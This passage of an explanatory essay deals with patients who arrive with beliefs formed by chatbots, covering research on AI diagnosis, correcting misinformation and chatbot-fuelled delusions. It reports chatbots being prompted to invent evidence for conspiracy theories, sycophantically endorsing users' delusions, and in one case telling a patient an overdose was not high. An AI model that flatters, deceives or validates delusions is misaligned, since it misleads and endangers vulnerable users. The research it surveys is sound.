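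Agreeing with a client's belief may be as risky as disagreeing with it. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians saw a list of possible diagnoses early in a case. Those whose own first idea appeared on the list tended to ask for less information, feel more certain and change their minds less when ambiguous evidence came in. A doctor who suspects carpal tunnel syndrome and then hears Marta suggest it may feel that he has a second opinion. But if she has described only the symptoms that the chatbot drew attention to, the two opinions are not really independent.

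It is unclear how well training protects professionals. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Fluent explanations swayed people with clinical training much less, but still had some effect. But in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues found that 124 medical students, trainees and doctors all anchored on an earlier assessment, with no significant difference by level of training. The studies used different tasks, so both results may hold.

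Specific knowledge seems to help more than general caution. In *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) gave trainee doctors cases with a prominent but misleading detail. The trainees slowed down and felt less confident on these cases, as if they suspected something was wrong, but the extra time did not explain who avoided the error. Those who did best knew which features separate one diagnosis from the other. Medical students may fail in a simpler way, by settling on a diagnosis too soon. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) attribute the errors to this "premature closure" in a similar experiment with 58 students. For Marta's hand, the professional needs to know that the nerve at the wrist does not supply the little finger.

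One field experiment should show whether doctors respond differently when a suggested diagnosis comes from AI. In *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, Burtch (2026) registered a plan to send simulated patients, run by a generative AI model, to between 288 and 960 doctors who consult online. The patients offer no diagnosis, one from AI, or one from a friend of a friend, and the study measures whether the doctor's diagnosis and plan are right. The friend-of-a-friend group separates the effect of hearing any suggestion from the effect of hearing that AI made it. The visits were due to end in January 2026, but no results seem to have appeared. The public registration also does not specify whether the suggested diagnosis is correct, and the results will be hard to interpret without knowing that.

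For now, it is probably safest for the doctor to hear the symptoms in the patient's own words, think of two or three explanations himself, and only then read the chat. Marta spoiled the first step by opening with her diagnosis, but the doctor can still think of his own explanations before he touches her hand.

### When the chatbot is right and the doctor is wrong

All this could make doctors too quick to reject what patients tell them. Doctors also make mistakes, and patients notice some that other professionals miss. I.M. Matters' *Bringing patients onto the diagnostic team* (2024) describes research in which patients and clinical reviewers separately looked for problems in how a diagnosis was handled. The patients raised 51 concerns and the reviewers found 31, but only 11 were on both lists. The reviewers noticed missing tests and referrals, while the patients noticed inaccurate notes,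 poor communication and doctors who did not take them seriously. Some of the 40 concerns that only patients raised may have been unfounded, but a doctor who relied on colleagues to find errors would not have heard about any of them.

Chatbots now give patients much stronger grounds for disagreeing. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and EconoTimes gives the details in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

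| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The system could request more information, order tests and revise its answer as the results came in, rather than just read a finished summary. The physicians worked alone, though, and a generalist would normally call a specialist about a patient this puzzling. That is a weaker explanation for the gap on the emergency cases, because generalists see such patients all the time.

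MedBound Times reports that o1, an older OpenAI model, got 78% of complex published cases right and did better than experienced doctors on real emergency patients. Both results come from an April 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues, which compared o1 with doctors on 76 emergency cases. So the advantage is not confined to invented patients.

These results don't mean that Marta's chatbot is more likely to be right than her doctor. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes MAI-DxO as a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts, whereas Marta typed a question into an ordinary chatbot. The simulation supplied the test results MAI-DxO needed, while her chatbot could at best have told her to get a nerve test. The facts in a simulated case are also accurate and carefully written, and the simulated patient has no preferred explanation.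 In the Oxford trial, models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own but did far worse when people used them.

The hard cases are also unusual. Journals publish cases because they are rare or instructive, and a system that is good at finding rare diseases could be a nuisance to the thousands of people whose hands are numb because of how they sleep. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently. Its results should be much more informative about someone like Marta.

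For now, the evidence suggests that a good model given the right facts may be better at diagnosis than a generalist, but that patients often don't give it those facts. Marta's doctor can examine her and has her records, so if he and the chatbot disagree, he should start by comparing the information each had. If she never told the chatbot that her little finger was numb, he can explain the disagreement and probably trust his own view. If she told the chatbot about an underactive thyroid but forgot to tell him, he should reconsider his view, because an underactive thyroid makes carpal tunnel syndrome more likely.

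If both had the same facts, he needs a check that depends on neither of them, such as a nerve test or a colleague who has not heard either answer. Di Palma and colleagues also treat disagreement as a reason to look for missing information and to get a second opinion when the stakes are high enough.

Challenging the chatbot in front of the patient is a poor substitute. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test of ten models in which asking "Are you sure?", with no new information, made them less accurate overall because they abandoned more correct answers than incorrect ones. Telling the chatbot what the doctor thinks would encourage it to agree with him. If he wants to try again, he should type in the missing facts and leave out both diagnoses.

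He should also judge each part of the chatbot's advice separately. Baidu's ERNIE Bot recommended unnecessary tests but gave the correct diagnosis 77.3% of the time, more often than human doctors. A chatbot could be right that Marta has carpal tunnel syndrome but wrong that she needs a scan.

Lawyers have a harder time finding an independent check. Marta's lawyer can look up a filing deadline, but no test will show whether Marta's chance of winning is 30% or 80%. The closest substitute is an estimate from another lawyer who reads the time sheets before hearing either number.

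## What corrects a false belief that came from a chatbot?

Marta's doctor has examined her and found that the nerve is trapped at her elbow, but she still believes the diagnosis she got from the chatbot. Experiments on conspiracy theories provide the most direct evidence on whether people give up beliefs that a chatbot has persuaded them of.

### Undoing what a chatbot has just argued

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. In the one that used the standard version of GPT-4o, 814 people each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their belief from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. Each person then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had randomly assigned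 to argue for or against the theory and had allowed to invent evidence. Half the conversations lasted less than six minutes.

Belief rose by 11.9 points on average when the chatbot argued for the theory, and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

The people who had heard the case for the theory then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They had a second conversation with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. Belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

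The results were similar for 1,092 people who talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Their belief rose by 13.6 points, then fell after a correction to 5.8 points below the starting level. In the last experiment, with 1,272 people, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and lowered belief by 14 points. Corrections reversed the increases in this experiment too.

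In that experiment, a chatbot had argued some people out of a theory, and their belief in it remained lower after a corrective conversation. This suggests that checking for false statements can leave a sound conclusion intact, as a doctor would want when the chatbot's conclusion was right.

False statements were only part of the problem, since belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of GPT-4o conversations with the most accurate claims. A chatbot can mislead by choosing true statements that suggest a false conclusion, so a professional who checks its answer sentence by sentence may find nothing to correct.

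### Why an appointment may be harder

These corrections worked under favourable conditions that a doctor can't count on.

- **The correction came at once.** The false belief was minutes old, whereas Marta has had hers for days and has bought a splint.
- **Another AI gave it.** That AI had the whole transcript and unlimited patience. Marta's doctor has her summary and a few minutes.
- **The researchers told people they had probably been misled.** A doctor rarely knows this about a particular conversation, and real chatbot errors, as *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) points out, come without warning.
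- **The participants began uncertain.** Marta was fairly sure before she typed anything, because of her colleague.

Participants also gave their last rating straight after the correction, so the experiments can't show whether the theory regained its appeal later. Everyone who had heard the case for the theory received both the notice and the second conversation, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

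Related research narrows some of these gaps. The studies below show that people with firm beliefs also change their minds. The AI may not be essential either. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) cites an experiment in which the chatbot's arguments worked about as well when participants thought they came from a human expert. But an AI still produced the arguments, and it could find relevant evidence on almost any topic in seconds.

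### Discussing a belief without correcting it

A cautious professional might prefer to talk the belief over with the client and let her notice the problem herself. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested a similar approach with chatbots. American adults who worked full-time rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions about money on a scale from −100 to 100, without being told that they were misconceptions. Each person then worked on the one they agreed with most.

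In the second of three studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups and analysed results from 721 of them. They counted a belief as entrenched if it had become at least five points stronger.

| What the person did | Average change, compared with the unrelated task | Beliefs entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot told to correct the belief | About 49 points weaker | 8% |
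| Discussed it with a chatbot not told to correct it | No clear change | 28% |
| Wrote down their own reasons for it | No clear change | 20% |
| Did an unrelated task | – | 11% |

Discussion barely changed the average belief but made entrenchment more common. One likely reason is that GPT-4o, the model in the study, did not reliably identify the misconceptions as false. When the researchers repeatedly asked it how far it agreed with each one, its average answer agreed with several of them. A newer model might dispute misconceptions more often without being instructed to.

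The 49-point figure may be too high. Only the corrective chatbot held a conversation of several turns, and the researchers removed people who strayed from the topic. The corrective group lost 24% of its members this way, compared with 5% or less in the other groups, and those removed may have been the least willing to listen.

In the first study, the correction still had a detectable effect ten days later among participants who returned. Beliefs had moved towards neutral rather than into disagreement, so a client who starts to doubt a bad investment may still not be convinced that it is bad.

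The third study varied how sophisticated the chatbot's explanations were. Explanations matched to the person's financial knowledge weakened the belief by 54 points, while simpler ones weakened it by about 25. Explanations above the person's level did about as well as matched ones. People also rated the chatbot as less competent when it gave simpler explanations. An accountant whose client arrives with a page of tax terms may therefore do better to explain slightly above the client's level than below it.

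The entrenchment result gives Marta's doctor a reason to correct her belief after asking about it. If he invites her to explain why she thinks she has carpal tunnel syndrome, then nods and moves on, he may leave the belief firmer than he found it. This is an inference from people typing to a computer about money, but correcting the belief takes him little extra effort.

### Which part of the conversation does the work

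Ross and colleagues conclude that the chatbot must intend to correct the belief, but *Just the Facts* suggests a simpler explanation. In that paper, Costello, Pennycook and Rand took a corrective dialogue known to reduce belief in conspiracy theories and changed one feature at a time. The 1,290 people in their first study began with an average belief of about 82 out of 100.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
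|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 points |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI aimed to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI argued without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. The study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so the other changes may have had smaller effects.

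The version meant to inform worked without any instruction to persuade, but it still supplied evidence against the belief. The discussion chatbot in the financial study often did not supply such evidence. Correction probably depends on the person receiving the counterevidence, whatever the speaker's intention.

The informing version also built much less rapport than the original and worked just as well, so warmth alone is unlikely to correct Marta's belief. A doctor's warmth can still help, because she may never mention the chatbot to a doctor she finds cold.

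A second study, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, compared the dialogue with a single message written for each person. The dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, the message by 11.8 and a conversation on an unrelated topic by 1.4. The message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, though the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 100%. A single message may therefore be useful to professionals who have only ten minutes with each client.

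A standard leaflet may correct a false belief much less than a conversation does. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who held conspiracy theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the days after each event, a corrective dialogue lowered belief by about seven points more than an unrelated conversation did. A list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point more than the unrelated conversation. Few facts were available so early, and the list could not respond to each person's reasons. A leaflet on nerve problems has the same limitation, because it can't mention Marta's colleague.

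The evidence on how long these effects last is mixed. *Just the Facts* reports that belief was still lower two months after the original 2024 experiment. After the Trump study, people who had received the dialogue were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the next attempt on his life. After the Kirk study, the dialogue had no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting, although general belief in conspiracies was about three points lower. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations built no lasting skill at judging new claims, so Marta could believe her doctor about the elbow and still trust the next confident answer she gets.

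### What stays behind after a correction

People often keep using information they know has been retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Marta could agree that her wrist is fine, pass a quiz on the subject, and still avoid typing because it "strains the nerve".

Misinformation usually has only a small influence after it has been corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05 between having received corrected misinformation and holding accurate beliefs, where zero would mean that no influence remained. Corrections worked less well if the misinformation seemed to come from a credible source, if people had met it several times, or if time had passed before the correction. They worked better when they came from the source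 of the error. All four findings put the doctor at a disadvantage, because Marta regarded the chatbot as knowledgeable, may have asked it more than once, and waited days for an appointment with somebody else.

Researchers have disagreed about whether corrections of scientific claims work, mostly because they were measuring two different things. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 30 out of 100 if they have never heard it, 50 after reading it, and 40 after reading it and then a correction. The correction lowered belief from 50 to 40, so it worked, but belief stayed above 30, so some of the misinformation survived. Averaging the first difference as plus 10 and the second as minus 10 gives zero, which makes the correction appear to have done nothing.

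Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis combined the two in this way and found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this average had led other researchers to think corrections were useless. Chan and Albarracín (2025) answered in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that they had never said corrections were useless. They put the effect of the correction itself at 0.39, meaning the average corrected person believes the claim less than about 65% of uncorrected people do. In a separate response, they put the surviving influence at 0.34.

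A doctor can infer from the first figure that correcting a false belief is worth the effort, and from the second that some of the belief is likely to remain. The 0.39 may be a little high, because studies in which corrections failed seem to have gone unpublished.

An earlier review, *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), gives effects as correlations, which can be converted to the same scale if the groups compared were of equal size.

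| Kind of misinformation | Correlation | Approximate effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All 65 tests | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Health | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Invented for the experiment | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Already circulating in the real world | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Nobody invented Marta's belief for an experiment, so it is more like the last row than the one above it.

### Giving people something to believe instead

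A false belief can explain something a person wants to understand. Marta believes that carpal tunnel syndrome makes her fingers go numb. If the doctor only tells her that this is wrong, she still has a numb hand but no explanation for it. She may go back to the old explanation because it is better than none.

*Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* varied whether a correction referred to the misinformation directly or vaguely and whether it offered an alternative. Corrections with an alternative reduced people's reliance on the misinformation by about 2.5 points on the study's measure, whether the reference was direct or vague. Without an alternative, a direct correction reduced it by 1.9 points and a vague one had no effect. "You can't believe everything you read online" is an example of this last kind.

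The same applies outside medicine. A librarian who tells Marta that her article does not exist can help her find a real one. Her lawyer could replace "you will win" with an explanation of what usually happens to such claims and why the time sheets weaken hers.

Teachers have a written version of this method, called the refutation text. The writer states the misconception, says that it is wrong, and explains what is right. For the students whose feedback confused two kinds of variable, the text might begin, "Many people think that small, medium and large are just names, like red and green. That is wrong, because they also have an order." An ordinary textbook passage would give the correct definition and not mention the mistake, so a student could read it without noticing that it contradicts what she believes.

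Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, combined 294 results from 71 articles and found a consistent advantage for refutation texts over ordinary ones. None of the 26 features they examined made the advantage larger or smaller. The benefit faded after a delay in some of the studies they cite, but lasted six months in one. The review left out interactive teaching, so it applies more directly to a handout than to a conversation.

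Several other features of a correction seem to matter less than professionals might expect:

- **Where the error came from.** Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, found no benefit from explaining that the misinformation was a deception or an honest mistake. Marta's doctor can probably skip the lecture on hallucination.
- **The order.** *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* compared putting the false claim between two true statements with putting it first. Both worked well on false claims about cancer, and neither was better.
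- **Telling it as a story.** In *You don't have to tell a story!*, corrections in narrative form did no better than plain ones.
- **The tone, at least online.** Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *You're definitely wrong, maybe*, found that the style of a correction on social media had little effect.

In *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, people believed a correction more if it came from someone with expertise and integrity. A doctor has a better chance of showing both than a stranger online.

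Even a good correction weakens with time. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, correcting a claim explained 49% of the remaining variation in people's reliance on it when they were tested immediately, and 7% after a delay. Some of that drop is harmless, because people had also begun to forget the misinformation. But *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites research in three countries in which the effect of fact-checks about COVID-19 disappeared within weeks. Simple reminders make corrections last longer, according to *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026). A sentence in the visit summary or a message two weeks later would be an easy way to remind people.

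### When more facts are not enough

Some patients hold a false belief because it supports a distrust of drug companies, a fear of side effects, or some other concern. Motivational interviewing, which began as a treatment for substance abuse, is designed for people who are reluctant to change. With a patient who is unsure about a vaccine, the doctor builds trust, finds out what matters to her, asks permission before giving information, and accepts that the decision is hers, without trying to refute her. In a newer method, empathetic refutational interviewing, the doctor also begins by asking about her concerns and acknowledging what is reasonable in them, but then explains why the misconception is wrong and offers an alternative.

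Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of either method in real appointments, reported in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*. They assigned 30 Romanian GPs to training in one of the methods or to no training. The GPs then talked to 334 patients who were hesitant about the flu or HPV vaccine.

Patients' attitudes improved by 1.23 points after the refutational interviews, 0.96 after the motivational ones and 0.28 after ordinary conversations. But the refutational group started out the most hostile to vaccines, so they had the most room to improve. After the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between doctors, the effect on attitudes was no longer significant. Patients of GPs trained in refutation were still more willing to get vaccinated than those of untrained GPs. More patients in the motivational group booked an appointment.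 With about ten doctors per group, a few unusually persuasive GPs could account for much of the difference between groups.

A far larger trial, reported in *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention*, randomised ten American veterans' health facilities and trained staff at some of them in motivational interviewing. Among 338,718 veterans, COVID-19 vaccination did not differ significantly between the trained and untrained facilities. Many of those veterans may never have had a motivational interviewing conversation, so the result does not show that the conversations failed, only that training staff does not guarantee that patients' decisions will change.

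Marta isn't deeply committed to her belief about her wrist, so plain evidence may be enough to correct it. A patient who has stopped taking his cholesterol tablets because a chatbot confirmed his suspicions about drug companies may need the slower approach.

### One consultation, step by step

Suppose Marta's little finger is numb while her thumb, index and middle fingers feel normal. Her grip is still strong. The doctor has seen her conversation with the chatbot and knows she never told it which fingers were affected. The table shows how he could correct her and whether each step has been tested or only recommended.

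| Step | What he might say | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "What did it tell you, and what worried you most?" | Tested only as part of the interviewing methods above |
| Keep what is right | "You were right that a nerve is trapped, and right to come in." | Tested, in simulated visits about vaccines |
| Name the specific error | "But the trouble isn't at your wrist." | Tested, mainly in writing |
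| Give the missing fact | "The nerve to your little finger runs behind your elbow. Bending your arm in your sleep stretches it." | Tested, in writing and in chatbot dialogues |
| Check understanding | "So that I know I've explained it properly, what will you do tonight?" | Recommended; not tested on beliefs from chatbots |
| Agree what would change the plan | "If it's no better in six weeks, we'll test the nerve. If your grip weakens, come back straight away." | Recommended only |

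The second step draws on online experiments described by Fasce and colleagues, in which people hesitant about vaccines trusted a doctor more if the doctor showed empathy before refuting their views. The last step follows Di Palma and colleagues, who recommend following up on whatever is uncertain and keeping the plan open to revision. No one appears to have tested the whole sequence on patients who got information from AI.

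The fourth step is the most important. The doctor can make it concrete by tapping behind Marta's elbow, which may make her little finger tingle. That is evidence from her own arm that no chatbot could have provided. It also explains why the chatbot went wrong without making her feel foolish, because she had no reason to know that the finger mattered.

He learns more from her answer to the fifth question than from a nod. If she says she will put the splint back on, he has found out in ten seconds that the correction has not changed what she plans to do. He can then suggest wrapping a towel around her elbow to keep it straight at night.

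The last step protects her if he is the one who is wrong. If they agree on the nerve test in advance, she can disagree without having to win an argument.

If the examination had pointed to her wrist, he would use the same sequence, but the third and fourth steps would confirm her belief. He should still tell her which finding convinced him, so that her confidence rests on the examination rather than the chatbot's agreement with her guess. People with cyberchondria, who may get only brief relief from a good answer, and people with fixed delusions need more than this sequence.

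### Dismissing the chatbot, or reading its answer together

Most doctors do not seem to dismiss patients who bring up AI. Of the 524 people in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* who had discussed AI information with a doctor, 58.2% described the doctor's reaction as collaborative, 24.4% as neutral, 5.7% as dismissive and 2.7% as defensive. These figures exclude patients who did not raise the subject, some of whom may have expected a bad reaction.

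The effect of dismissal on trust is uncertain. In earlier surveys of patients who had searched the internet, patients tended to be less satisfied when their doctor seemed threatened, but no experiment seems to have compared dismissal with a proper answer and measured trust or belief afterwards. The experiments on corrections do suggest that dismissal is unlikely to work, since "Please don't use those tools" contains no fact about Marta's hand and no other explanation for it. Bluntness alone may not be a problem, since people changed their minds just as much in an open debate with the AI.

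A chatbot's disagreement with a doctor need not by itself damage the patient's trust in the doctor. The newly diagnosed cancer patients whom Alemdar and colleagues interviewed trusted the chatbot less when it contradicted their physician. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that when the two disagreed, patients mostly asked for clarification or saw another doctor, and rarely sided with the AI. Those whose chatbot agreed with the doctor tended to trust the doctor more, perhaps partly because they treated the agreement as independent confirmation, which it often isn't.

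No trial appears to have tested whether reading the chatbot's answer together corrects beliefs better than simply explaining the error. Reading it together may help because the doctor can see the claim he needs to correct, and he may find a sentence about the elbow that Marta overlooked. In the conspiracy experiments, the correcting AI also worked from the full transcript.

The doctor could have Marta ask the chatbot again and specify which fingers are numb, since people accept a correction more readily from the source of the error. If the chatbot now places the problem at the elbow, she learns where the problem is and how much her first question left out. If it still says the wrist, the doctor has to explain why he disagrees, and he is in a harder position than before he suggested asking again.

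A doctor also has to say what is wrong with the chatbot's answer. In the financial study, people most often became surer of a misconception when it was discussed but not corrected. Scrolling through the conversation, saying "that's interesting" and running out of time could have a similar effect.

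## What if the chatbot has strengthened a delusion?

Daniel, another invented example, works in the same warehouse as Marta. For six weeks he has spent most of each night talking to a chatbot. He believes it has become conscious and chosen him to tell the world, and he has stopped going to work so that he can prepare. His doctor opens a new conversation with the same chatbot, which denies being conscious. Daniel says its developer forces it to lie to everyone except him.

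A tap behind the elbow might change Marta's mind, but Daniel turns evidence against his belief into further support for it. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of delusion in the two main diagnostic manuals. Both describe a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence, and one adds that the person's culture does not share it. Delusions are the best-known symptom of psychosis, which can also involve disorganised thinking and hallucinations, in the clinical sense of perceiving things that are not there.

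The content of a belief is often not enough to identify a delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious, and few of those people can be psychotic. Daniel's doctor should worry about how certain Daniel is, the special role he has given himself, and the sleep and work he has lost.

The corrective conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs may therefore do little for Daniel. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. Psychiatrists also commonly warn that arguing can make a patient stop trusting the clinician, although the research on chatbots has not tested this. Agreeing with Daniel would repeat the chatbot's mistake. His doctor can instead ask how he came to believe this, take his exhaustion seriously, and calmly tell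 Daniel that he sees it differently.

### How a chatbot and a user could build a shared story

The proposed mechanism starts with sycophancy and results in what Au Yeung and colleagues call an "echo chamber of one". Someone mentions an unusual idea, and the chatbot agrees and adds detail. The person comes back with a stronger version, which the chatbot develops further. In a long conversation, the chatbot's own earlier replies become part of the text it continues from. If it also remembers previous chats, the story can carry over to the next day.

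Shah and Morrin (2026) had the transcript of such a conversation for their paper, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A London man in his thirties with no psychiatric history had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total and talked at length to ChatGPT (GPT-4o). When he asked whether he had "completed life", it told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it told him that he was not broken but expanding.

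The chatbot also advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness, and lack of sleep can also bring on mania. The transcript shows that the chatbot endorsed his delusions, but not whether he would have recovered sooner if he hadn't used it.

### Which parts of the mechanism researchers have tested

Much of the literature is still theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis". Six were conceptual, and one tested models on invented users.

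The evidence that chatbots agree with delusional users is strong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. But the researchers looked for people whose conversations had gone badly, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

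Mehta and colleagues used logs from 19 people to estimate who influenced whom. In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with each turn. An influence of strength 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that the next message will express a delusion. The last column below is derived from the other two.

| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until it halves | Strength after three turns |
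|---|---|---|---|
| Person on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |
| Person on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |

The person had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's own earlier messages kept the delusion going for longer. The statistical model fitted the logs much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the person. This supports a feedback loop, but it shows only that the chatbot's messages helped predict the person's. Something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless week, could have driven both.

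Experiments have tested the effect of long conversations only on models. For *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), researchers replayed real conversations from 18 users who had experienced delusions and had current models write the next reply. When they added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

The choice of model mattered more. GPT-4o produced delusional content, such as endorsing the user's delusion, in about 50% of its replies, compared with 16% for the newer GPT-5.4. Newer or larger models were not always better, and one version of Grok 4.20 did so in about 70% of its replies. These percentages are high partly because the researchers selected conversations in which a chatbot had already behaved badly.

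Evidence about chatbots' memory is much weaker. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that users and their relatives had sent to a support group. The researchers judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of these. In the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats in April 2025, but in the same month it acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, so the dates don't show which change, if either, contributed. They may also reflect when the group began collecting reports, in August 2025, when harm from the previous few months would have been fresh in people's minds.

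Simulations can at least show that a chatbot's sycophancy could strengthen false beliefs. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a perfectly rational simulated user became confident in an outlandish belief after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it. Because the simulated user still responded to evidence, the result may explain how someone reaches a strange belief better than it explains why a delusion resists correction.

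In the decisive experiment, researchers would randomly assign vulnerable people either to a chatbot that agrees with their delusions or to one that does not. Mehta and colleagues point out that this would be unethical.

### What Korean psychiatrists saw

Psychiatrists already see these patients. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, open to all members of the Korean Neuropsychiatric Association between October and December 2025. Of the 408 who took part, 326 were specialists and 82 were trainees. The researchers analysed written answers to three open questions, and 311 people gave a usable answer to at least one. The question about memorable experiences with AI drew 218 usable answers, which two researchers independently sorted by theme.

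Some psychiatrists described patients whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. Others had patients who spent most of the day talking to a chatbot or felt that it understood them better than their family did. One patient took an overdose after ChatGPT said the dose was not high. Another came in angry because a chatbot's diagnosis differed from the psychiatrist's. The psychiatrist turned out to be right, and the patient had told the chatbot only about the symptoms they acknowledged having.

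Chatbots also helped some patients. One advised a patient to seek care, and the patient did. Another gave a suicidal patient a crisis line number, which led to contact with services. A patient who had rarely confided in anyone became more open in treatment after practising with a chatbot. Another patient asked ChatGPT for help organising their feelings rather than for comfort, and their psychiatrist saw the symptoms improve.

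Kim and colleagues found that psychiatrists tended to describe light use as helpful and heavy use as harmful. But heavy use can also result from illness. One psychiatrist noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed, and suggested that monitoring their use might help predict a relapse.

The survey shows what can happen, but not how often. Many answers were only a few words long, some may have been second-hand, and nobody checked the chatbot conversations. Psychiatrists with a striking story also had more reason to write it down.

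### What the Danish records can show

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later looked for cases in the records of 53,974 patients seen by one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Aarhus University's *New research* summarises the study.

Among more than 10 million notes, 181 notes on 126 patients contained "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 likely misspellings. Two researchers read these and judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The main problem was delusions for 11 of these patients, suicidality or self-harm for six and an eating disorder for five. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

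It is tempting to turn the 38 into a rate, but the result depends on the denominator:

38 ÷ 53,974 ≈ 0.07% of all patients

38 ÷ 126 ≈ 30% of patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot

The first figure counts every patient whom nobody asked about chatbots as unharmed. The second is probably too high as a rate among users, because staff are more likely to record chatbot use when it worries them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate matches the first figure only by coincidence, because it includes signs of illness from any cause.

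The records don't prove cause either. A patient may talk to a chatbot all night because he is becoming manic, and no note can show how he would have fared without it. Østergaard thinks the 38 are only a small share of the cases. He may well be right that many went unrecorded, but the chatbot may also have made no difference to some of the 38.

### Five subjects to ask about

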